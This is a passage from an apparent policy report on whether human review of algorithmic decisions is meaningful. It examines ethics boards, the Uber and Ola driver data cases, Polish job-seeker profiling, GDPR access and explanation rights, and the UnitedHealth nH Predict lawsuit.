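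Smith may be right that the old advice was out of date, since the board had objected partly to errors that better software could reduce. But a working board with access to the test results could have checked his claim, and without one, outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

### What the West Midlands committee changed

West Midlands Police has had an ethics committee since 2019. Its members include academics, local residents and police representatives. The committee reviews projects from the force's data science team and can recommend that the force approve, change or reject them. Its members are unpaid, and it has no budget or powers of its own, so it is independent mainly in that most members don't work for the force.

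Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people and found that several projects had changed. One national model was said to predict with 54 per cent accuracy whether someone would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. The committee repeatedly objected that this wasn't good enough. The developers later found a coding error and the real figure was much lower. The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's concerns. The force also stopped its offender model from using records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing, which could have made the predictions reflect biased policing. A police interviewee said the model worked just as well without them.

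Some of the committee's influence does not appear in its minutes. A body without a veto can gain something close to one if nobody wants to go ahead without its approval. One member of the data team described warning colleagues that the committee would not like a proposal it had not yet seen. Another police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while people waited for permission that the committee had no power to give.

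Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* discloses that the committee's chair, Marion Oswald, led this research, although other team members did the interviews and analysis. Outsiders can't easily check the findings, because no public document systematically records whether the force followed each piece of advice. The committee often didn't see projects again after officers had started using them. One police interviewee thought the members focused on privacy and discrimination and paid too little attention to the harm a tool might prevent. The minutes give that complaint some support, since they explicitly mention the right to life only once.

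The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* covers the following year and comes from the committee itself, now called a panel. It records that the panel considered a chatbot for non-emergency calls several times. After members raised concerns, the force told callers that they were not talking to a person and let them bypass the chatbot to reach one, an option the original design apparently lacked. The chatbot went into use with these changes. The panel also asked the force to bring back an algorithm for predicting serious harm in stalking cases after further development, because it might produce many false alarms and missed cases.

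A committee can review only what people bring to it. A chief constable apologised after his force's report about a ban on visiting football fans wrongly referred to a match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv. He said the error came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, The JC reported. An employer could have the same problem if its ethics board approved a hiring tool but a busy manager pasted applications into a chatbot instead.

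### Ethics washing

A company that appoints respected advisers may gain a better reputation whether or not it listens to them. Schuett and colleagues call it "ethics washing" when a company adopts ethical principles mainly for public relations, and the same charge applies to boards. They note that a famous member adds "glamor" the company can use in its publicity. Advisers who can't publish are especially useful for this purpose, because nobody outside learns which advice the company ignored.

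The usual reply is that advice can change a product before any law applies to it. Axon kept facial recognition out of its cameras for years when most places had no law against it, and West Midlands callers could reach a person without waiting for legislation. But Axon also faced a wider backlash against facial recognition, which led large technology companies to pause sales to police, so we can't credit its decision to the board alone.

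One way to judge the charge in a particular case is to check whether the organisation gave up something it wanted. Telling callers that they are talking to a chatbot is a small concession. The weapons model was too inaccurate to be much of a loss, and removing stop-and-search records didn't make the force's predictions worse. Smith did want the drones, and he announced them despite the board's vote. These cases are good evidence that ethicists can improve or delay a project, but much weaker evidence that they can stop one that management is determined to pursue.

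### A board that can disagree

Schuett and colleagues list ways to make an ethics board harder to ignore. A company can set up the board as a separate legal entity and sign a contract that makes its decisions binding. The company could still disobey, but it would then be in breach of contract. A formation committee could choose the first members carefully, which might have helped Google, and those members could choose their successors. The company should be able to remove a member only for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because it dislikes a decision.

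A board's funding and access to information matter too. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, gets its money through a trust that Meta funds several years in advance. In 2023 it was the only such board whose decisions were binding. Because a company may withhold bad news or bury it in long documents, a board also needs its own contacts among the staff and the power to hire outside experts. It should be able to call a meeting itself, or it may be unable to respond to an emergency.

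These proposals come from reasoning and a handful of examples, not from comparing successful boards with failed ones. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with real power. They also warn that other teams may check risks less thoroughly if they assume the board is doing it.

Schuett and colleagues write about companies that develop advanced AI, and an employer with 2,000 applicants is unlikely to set up a trust. But they point out that one external board could serve several companies, so employers in the same industry could share one. The hiring tool's supplier could also appoint a board, whose advice on the default cut-off would affect every customer that keeps it.

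An employer could also copy the West Midlands rule about giving reasons, which costs almost nothing. For example, if its advisers recommended a cut-off of 40 and the director preferred 50, the director would have to explain in writing why 18 suitable applicants did not justify ten hours of a manager's time.

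## What can civil society groups and unions do?

An ethics board sees what the organisation that appointed it chooses to show. Campaign groups and unions often have to find out from outside what a human reviewer does, because companies seldom invite campaign groups in and many would rather not deal with unions. The best evidence for both groups comes from the people the company made decisions about, who have a legal right to see much of what is in their own files.

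### How outsiders reconstruct a review

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to answer. British law gives people a similar right. A rejected applicant can ask for the tool's score, any notes about her and the dates when somebody looked at her file. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Finnish bank, that people can learn when and why staff consulted their data, though usually not who did.

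One applicant's answer rarely proves much. If the log shows that the hiring manager confirmed a rejection at 14:02, nobody can tell how long she spent on it. But suppose 40 of the 1,200 rejected applicants pool their answers, and all 40 confirmations fall within the same five-hour afternoon. If a tenth of the rejections had been confirmed at some other time, the chance of 40 random applicants all falling within that afternoon would be only about 1.5 per cent. So the manager very probably confirmed at least 1,080 rejections in five hours, spending less than 17 seconds on each on average. The 40 are volunteers rather than a random sample, but there is no obvious reason why the time of a rejection would affect who volunteers. The group also needs to know the total number of rejections, which the employer may have to reveal in court.

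Experts can then try to work out the tool's rules from the pooled files, for example by checking whether applicants with foreign qualifications score lower than others with similar careers. Once the group has a plausible account of how the process works, it can complain to a regulator or sue, and a court can order the company to disclose the missing details.

All this depends on companies answering access requests. In its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb reported that only 16.5 per cent of the access requests it had sent over eight years got satisfactory replies. Another 53.7 per cent got incomplete replies, and almost 30 per cent got none. noyb probably picks companies it already distrusts, so other companies may do better. A group can also complain about a missing answer, but it must win that complaint before it can begin the dispute it needed the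 information for.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The best-documented investigation of this kind concerns drivers whom Uber shut out of its app between 2018 and 2020 for alleged fraud. Four of them went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The British App Drivers & Couriers Union supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain and use their data. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, six Uber drivers and three drivers for its rival Ola Cabs brought related cases over access to their data.

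Uber said that people had made the deactivation decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then decided. Internal protocols told them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. On paper this is a better safeguard than most employers offer, and the district court accepted it in March 2021. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the court held the deactivations were not automated because both employees had to agree.

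The drivers won a partial victory in 2021, when the court rejected Uber's argument that they were abusing data protection law by making their requests collectively. The court also confirmed that unions and groups such as Worker Info Exchange could set up a data trust, a body that holds and analyses workers' pooled data, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*. But the union and Worker Info Exchange complained that the rulings made drivers show that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation of it, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

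A company can claim that a person made a decision, use that claim to refuse to explain its software, and so withhold the information that would help a driver test the claim.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what Uber could show about its reviewers, who worked in an office in Krakow. Uber did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, or how they had influenced the decisions. Three of the four drivers had not been given a chance to be heard. Uber also gave no examples of its risk team talking to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", and that the company had broken Article 22 of the GDPR.

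The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible. An interview is weak proof of an open mind, since a manager can hold one after making a decision. But it lets the driver mention facts that the software never recorded, which two people in Krakow can't learn by only looking at a fraud report.

The court found that Uber had failed to prove that its Krakow staff thought about the software's output before approving it, but it did not find that they had approved it without thinking. This matters to any group planning a similar case, because outsiders will almost never have direct evidence of what a reviewer was thinking. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and said the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

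The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, pointed out that the court also treated the companies' systems for allocating rides, setting prices and calculating a "fraud probability score" as automated decision-making. A single fare makes little difference to a driver's income, but the court reasoned that Uber's pricing system affects every trip and so determines what a driver can earn.

### Trade secrets

Uber and Ola argued that an explanation would expose trade secrets and help cheats. The court ruled that this could not justify withholding everything. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

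Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, calls the rulings a partial victory. The court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, whereas Austria's data protection authority had applied it in 2020 to a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. That approach would also remove the circular problem, since a company could no longer avoid explaining its software by pointing to a reviewer.

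Uber responded to the judgment by sending more information about its human review, which the court had already dismissed, but still did not explain the automated flags to two of the drivers. In October 2023 a district judge ruled that it owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. She wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. She refused to cap the penalty and thought it could be a sufficient incentive to comply. That is debatable, since Uber's 2025 turnover amounts to about €4,000 every three seconds.

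Uber gave another driver an explanation that satisfied the judge. Its software had compared the rides he cancelled for a fee with those he completed, and flagged him for collecting a disproportionate number of fees in a short time. He wanted to know the ratio at which the software flags a driver. *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) reports that the judge let Uber keep the ratio secret, accepting that publishing it would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below the threshold.

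This is a reasonable place to stop for one driver. He can check whether the count is right and explain the cancellations, perhaps because passengers kept failing to appear. But neither he nor his union can argue that the threshold is too strict. An independent expert or a judge could examine it without publishing it. The EU's Court of Justice endorsed a similar approach in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

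The October ruling did not decide whether any of the drivers had committed fraud. They had lost their accounts at least three years earlier.

### One complaint for 171 drivers

In France, by contrast, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the data protection authority in 2020 on behalf of 171 drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped drivers request data about the algorithms that affected their work. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

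The complaint led to a €10 million fine in 2023 over information given to drivers and a €290 million fine in 2024 over data transfers to the United States. Then, in August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated deactivations (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). According to PPC Land, Uber made these deactivations from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped.

The regulator and the Court of Appeal examined different steps. The court case centred on staff who reviewed permanent deactivations for fraud. The fine concerned temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The regulator found no human involvement in any of these. A company can therefore truthfully say that a person reviews every final decision on fraud, even when drivers have already lost days of income to a temporary block that nobody reviewed.

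Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claims that the temporary suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent ones. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The appeal could take years, and the fine would not compensate anyone. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

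Complaints like this one depend on the rules about who may bring a case. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit group to complain or sue for them, but leaves each EU country to decide whether a group can act without such authorisation. Where authorisation is required, a group that suspects token review in hiring may struggle to find someone to represent, because a rejected applicant who believes that a manager read her application probably won't look for help, as a driver who knows he has lost his account may well do.

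Dutch law is more permissive and lets foundations bring collective claims for people with similar interests. One such foundation, WIE International, is suing Uber on behalf of everyone who has driven for it in seven countries since December 2020. The foundation claims in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber unlawfully automates pay and the allocation of rides. It wants Uber to stop, to delete the data behind its models and to compensate the drivers.

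For this case, the consultancy Oxera analysed trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests. It provisionally estimated that 48 per cent of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour because of the system, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7 per cent lost an average of £5,337. The claimant commissioned the work, and drivers who felt underpaid may have been more likely to request their data. Even so, no individual driver could have produced such an estimate from their own trips, and Uber will now have to answer it with its own evidence.

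### Poland's profiled job seekers

Groups can sometimes get an organisation's overall figures without collecting individual files, particularly from public bodies. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. GISWatch describes how staff interviewed each person at a computer and the system scored every entry from 0 to 8. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers, so the interview was less open than it looked. HIIG also reports that 2 per cent of people were placed in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

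The employment clerks mentioned earlier, who feared punishment for going against the system, could change a profile but did so in only about 0.58 per cent of cases. If the algorithm had put just 5 per cent of people in the wrong profile, the clerks could have corrected at most 12 per cent of its mistakes.

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for legislation in place of internal rules, an end to criteria based on stereotypes, and a right for unemployed people to appeal against their profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of labour offices said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

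Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights then challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have listed in an act which data the tool could use. The Tribunal agreed, and the government abolished the profiling in 2019.

The campaign succeeded on a legal ground unrelated to how rarely clerks changed a profile. A government that valued the tool could have put the list of data into an act and kept using it. It is sensible for campaigners who want to end a system to use whichever legal argument works, but this kind of victory does not show other organisations how to review decisions properly.

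It would also be harder to repeat against a company. No company has to give a campaign group its override rate, and a person who makes an access request learns only what happened to her. Even in Poland, outsiders could not easily check the statistics behind the tool. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that, because access to such algorithms is restricted, it is often unclear whether the models were applied correctly or the data were reliable. An independent audit of a company's tool usually needs the company's permission, which a union may be able to get as part of a deal.

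### Bargaining before the tool arrives

Workers' representatives can sometimes act before somebody loses a job or an account, whereas access requests and lawsuits begin afterwards. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The council also has a say over guidelines for selecting new staff, even if AI helps to write them. Since 2021, the law has presumed that the council needs an outside expert, paid by the employer, when it has to assess AI. In Spain, a 2021 law entitles works councils to know the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect hiring and working conditions.

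A German works council could use this position to improve the hiring manager's review. In exchange for its agreement, it might ask for two minutes for every red application, monthly override rates for each colour, and a promise that nobody will mark the manager down for disagreeing with the tool. It could also ask for a yearly test in which its own expert plants errors. These terms are easy to write into an agreement while the employer still needs the council's consent, but much harder to obtain once the tool is running.

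These powers have gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT at a company whose employees used it through their own accounts. The court held that the employer was not monitoring employees because it couldn't see what they did in those accounts. Collective agreements may also not cover gig workers. FNV, a Dutch union, argued that Uber's drivers were employees and should be covered by the taxi industry's collective agreement, but in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to classify them all as employees (Eurofound, 2026).

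Consultation can also leave workers worse off. If an employer shows the council a finished tool a week before launch, hears its comments and changes nothing, it can still tell applicants and judges that it consulted the workforce. The Dutch contact point for the OECD handles complaints that companies have ignored the organisation's guidelines on responsible business. In May 2025, in a dispute partly about consultation, it found that Uber's engagement with those affected fell short of meaningful two-way communication, and that the company's deactivations lacked transparency and an effective way to bring grievances. Mediation never started because the parties couldn't agree on its terms.

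Representatives can protect themselves by asking for the supplier's documents before the employer signs a contract and by keeping the right to publish their objections. They may also do better to refuse a seat on a committee that meets only after the decision, although they would then miss whatever they could have learned there.

### Sponsoring a law

A union can also try to change the rules for everyone. In California, organisations can sponsor bills by proposing them to a legislator and campaigning for them. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) and the Teamsters union co-sponsored SB 947, the law on automated discipline and dismissal. Governor Newsom signed it along with a bill, sponsored by a nurses' union, that keeps licensed health professionals in charge of clinical decisions. Earlier that month he had approved a bill that requires businesses to provide a human customer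 service representative within 15 minutes of a request.

Legislation protects workers who have no union and no money for a lawyer. But unions answer to their members, and the package of laws reflects this. One law stops the California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI, which protects jobs but barely addresses how well people check a machine's decisions. SB 947 leaves out job applicants, who don't pay union dues or vote in works council elections, and usually don't know one another. If anyone investigates on their behalf, it will probably be a group like noyb or Panoptykon, using access requests.

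### A narrower right to ask

The European Commission wants to limit those requests. Companies can already refuse a request, or charge for it, if it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would let them do the same when someone abuses their rights for purposes other than data protection. The Commission would also expect people to be more specific about what they want.

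The Commission presents the package as simplification that will make it easier to do business. One example of abuse in its draft is a person offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The German employers' association BDA complains in its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026) that employees use requests as leverage over severance pay, and that employers often receive offers to drop a request in exchange for money. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that people don't have to justify a request and that a company can't refuse one merely because its purpose lies outside data protection. A company can reasonably resent having to pay for a search through years of emails when a former employee is using the request to strengthen their bargaining position.

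How often this happens is less clear. In a survey described in noyb's *GDPR Omnibus*, more than 70 per cent of respondents said that access requests created only "some", "little" or no work. "Some" could mean a lot of work, and an average is a poor guide to the workload of a company in the middle of a severance dispute. Still, the survey is weak support for restricting the right of access for everyone.

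The Uber case shows how the restriction could harm workers. The drivers wanted to challenge their dismissals and establish how Uber set their pay, and Uber told the court in 2021 that this was an abuse. The Commission's wording would strengthen that argument for the next company that makes it. Verfassungsblog (2025) objects that a company can't know anyone's true intention, and that people could simply say they were interested in data protection. A union's lawyer would know to say so, but an applicant writing alone might not, and might give up if refused.

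Asking people to make specific requests is also a problem, because a driver can't ask for his "fraud probability score" until he knows it exists. Groups often learn of such scores from broad requests.

An official opinion on the Omnibus, summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, suggests the better test of whether the person has an abusive intention. That would catch someone who makes a request so they can be paid to withdraw it, but not a driver who wants to know why he lost his job. Companies and applicants would still argue about intentions, but over far fewer requests.

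*Netzpolitik*'s coverage of the European Trade Union Institute's study, *Digitaler Omnibus*, cites the Uber drivers' requests as an example of workers defending their rights, and warns that misuse of data at work could become harder to uncover. It also notes that the Commission made its proposal without comprehensively assessing the consequences. Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the institute, goes further in *The Digital Omnibus*, arguing that the package shifts the costs of the Commission's competitiveness agenda onto workers and society. The institute belongs to the union movement, so it is no more neutral than the employers' association, but its worry fits the findings of a study of ten EU countries for the German foundation FES, which concluded that workplace data rights are already widely underenforced.

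For now, an employer that receives requests from 40 rejected applicants generally has to answer them all, even if they all admit they are looking for grounds to sue.

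## What power do the people affected have?

Some of the 1,200 rejected applicants will have no union or campaign group to help them. One has driven forklifts for eight years and holds a foreign certificate that the screening tool doesn't recognise. The tool marked him red, and the hiring manager confirmed the rejection. To get an interview, he has to find out that a tool scored him, get an explanation, supply the missing fact and reach someone who can change the result, all before the employer fills the job.

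Researchers have paid the applicant less attention than the hiring manager. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that work on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system. Ji thinks the person being judged also needs room to understand, question and reshape the decision, even if the recruiter judges well with an AI system's help. The criticism applies to most of the experiments on human review, which measured what reviewers did with a recommendation and gave the people being judged no part. A good reviewer spares many applicants the need to complain, but a manager with 15 seconds probably doesn't know what this applicant's certificate allows him to do, and the applicant does.

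### Finding out

The GDPR requires a company to tell people, without being asked, if it makes solely automated decisions about them, and Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires similar notice. An employer that believes its manager makes the decisions won't give this notice. The ICO found that most of the employers it examined mistakenly believed this, so many applicants who should have been told about a tool probably never were.

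The AI Act will close part of this gap. From December 2027, deployers must tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so the duty will apply even if a manager clicks to approve each decision. Until then, the applicant can ask the employer for his data, but he is only likely to do so if he already suspects something. Notice may not help him much either because, as Crick points out, a general account of how a system works may give a person little basis for understanding what happened in their own case.

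### What an explanation has to contain

The leading European case on explanations, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that trade secrecy protected the rest. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score showing very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

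An Austrian federal court ruled against the agency in October 2019. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what an explanation must contain.

The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, it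 might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value on each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. These details would explain almost nothing to most people, but they would help to show whether the explanation CK got was true, which she had good reason to doubt.

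The Court of Justice left it to the data protection authority or court to check material that a company wants to keep secret, whether that is a trade secret or other people's data. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled out such blanket exclusions because the authority or court has to weigh each case, and added that this should not end in a refusal to provide any information at all.

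This is a sensible compromise, but a person has to complain or sue to benefit from it. By February 2025, CK had spent more than five years trying to enforce a ruling in her favour over a contract worth €120 a year, and her case still had to return to the court in Vienna.

### Two true explanations

An explanation of what would have changed the result is short and gives the person something to act on, but there is often more than one true explanation. Suppose the hiring tool gives 30 points for a recognised forklift certificate and five for each year of experience, and its cut-off is 60. The applicant's eight years earn him 40 points, so he would have reached the cut-off with either a recognised certificate or four more years of experience. The employer could truthfully tell him that he needed twelve years' experience, and he would probably give up. But if it told him that the tool found no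 recognised certificate, he could send a copy of his own that afternoon.

A useful explanation has to include what the tool looked for and didn't find, as well as the facts that counted against the person affected. It should also give that person a deadline for replying and the name or address of somebody who will read the reply. An employer that picks the least embarrassing true answer may satisfy a hurried inspector without helping the person affected at all.

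### When a person made the decision

The GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation only for solely automated decisions, a limit the Uber drivers ran into. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by covering significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

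But Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to have anyone reconsider the decision. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. It depends on the Act's delayed high-risk rules, so he can't rely on it yet.

### Somewhere to send the certificate

Even with a good explanation, he still needs to send new evidence to a person, and he can't do that by replying to a rejection from a no-reply address. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but his data may be accurate, because he doesn't hold the certificate the tool was looking for. The employer drew the wrong conclusion from that data.

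If the applicant's reply goes back to the hiring manager, she has to decide whether she made a mistake, with the red label still on her screen. A colleague who sees the application and the certificate, but neither the label nor the first decision, is better placed to judge. The colleague also needs an interview slot to offer. If the employer has filled them all, she can't change the outcome even if she fully agrees with the applicant.

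### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Patients with American health insurance have more formal rights of appeal than job applicants do. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide publicly funded cover, mainly to older people. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict, which predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. It does this by comparing the patient with others in a database of about six million.

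Internal documents obtained by the health news organisation STAT showed a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). On a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an average across many patients, an employee who agreed to four extra days for one patient would have to cut nearly four days from other patients' stays. Staff under such a target could disagree with the tool only occasionally.

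Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from it, and refused to show patients its reports because the information was proprietary. The company denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in September 2026, also denies the allegation about the 1 per cent target.

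Most of the original claims are no longer in the case, but those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The company's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court must decide whether they did. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to disclose documents about the tool's purpose, the incentives of staff who recommend care, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company does not have to disclose the tool's source code and rules, because the magistrate judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The documents on incentives are probably more useful than the code for showing whether doctors really made the decisions.

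The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict, in 2019. Because the company adopted both together, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and the judge has not yet certified a class. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

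### Two hundred appeals

The plaintiffs allege that about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal against denials and that more than 90 per cent of the denials patients appeal are reversed. They conclude that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. UnitedHealth Group denies this and says the 90 per cent figure appears to relate to the whole market. The 0.2 per cent figure is also doubtful, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans people buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

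Even if both figures were right, they wouldn't establish the error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, people would appeal 200 and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800. If appeals always reach the right answer, the number of wrong denials could be anything from 180 to 99,980, depending on how much more likely people are to appeal when the insurer has made a mistake.

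| Wrong denials out of 100,000 | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed | How much likelier an appeal is after a wrong denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | Equally likely |
| 50,000 | 0.36% | 0.04% | 9 times |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 0.02% | 81 times |

All three rows give 180 successful appeals and 20 failed ones. The 90 per cent error rate follows only if people with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal. That is hard to believe, since a doctor who is sure the insurer is wrong has more reason to help a patient appeal. People with good cases could also be less likely to appeal, since the sickest patients may have the strongest cases but be least able to pursue them.

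The US health department's inspector general reviewed 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 on a related question, whether to admit a patient to a skilled nursing facility at all (*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). Patients and their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed. They reversed 97 per cent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed denials, according to Becker's in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

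At these rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 18,000 appeals and 17,100 reversals. Insurers reversed at least 17 per cent of their denials, compared with less than 0.2 per cent on the lawsuit's figures. This is much stronger evidence that something is wrong with first decisions, even though 82,000 denials would remain unexamined. The success rate also suggests that many good cases never reach an appeal. If people were appealing in nearly all the good cases, the remaining appeals would be more doubtful and more of them would fail. But the figures cover requests for admission, whereas much of the lawsuit concerns care that the company stopped paying for. They also don't show what part nH Predict played.

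A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless. The original request may have lacked the right documents, as the health research organisation KFF explains in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). KFF also found that in 2025, large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of the appealed denials they had to report, compared with 43 per cent for large insurers on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace. The difference may come from the design of the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen on the marketplace. This gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to read the file properly first, although the two groups of patients also differ in other ways.

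Publishing success rates alone can mislead. The new federal rules that produced KFF's figures require insurers to post the share of appeals that succeed but not the number of people who appealed. An insurer that posts 0 per cent doesn't have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

### Winning too late

Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs in Minnesota, appealed and won. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, surgeons had immobilised her leg with pins, and her doctor sent her to a nursing facility for about three months. After two weeks, UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying. An independent reviewer reinstated her cover on 27 September 2023, but the company had issued a second denial the day before, for the following period. It issued another on 5 October, and this time the independent reviewer agreed with the company, although she still couldn't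 walk. She says she asked for the name of the doctor behind each denial and never got it, and that she paid about $10,000 herself.

The reviewer's change of mind supports the company's position, since an outsider also concluded that the patient no longer needed the care. But her first victory shows how little a single successful appeal can achieve. Both sides in the lawsuit agree that these reviewers can reinstate benefits in individual cases. The plaintiffs add that reviewers can't order an insurer to change how it uses its tool, so the next patient's case still starts with the tool's prediction.

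The lawsuit could change the company's practice, but it is slow. The lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, died in July 2023, before the lawsuit began. Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull were still suing in their own names when the complaint was amended in April 2024. By September 2026, all three had died and representatives of their estates had replaced them.

An insurer could prevent some of this harm by continuing to pay until an independent reviewer decides. It would sometimes pay for care it didn't owe, but it can absorb a few weeks' fees more easily than a patient with pins in her leg can. An employer could keep a few interview slots open until the deadline for challenges. If the forklift driver's reply arrives after that, the employer could guarantee him an interview for the next vacancy. Ji calls for "counterfactual reparation", meaning that institutions should acknowledge and make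 up for the alternatives people lose when an AI-mediated process fails them, and an interview six months later would be a modest example.

### Taking part before the tool arrives

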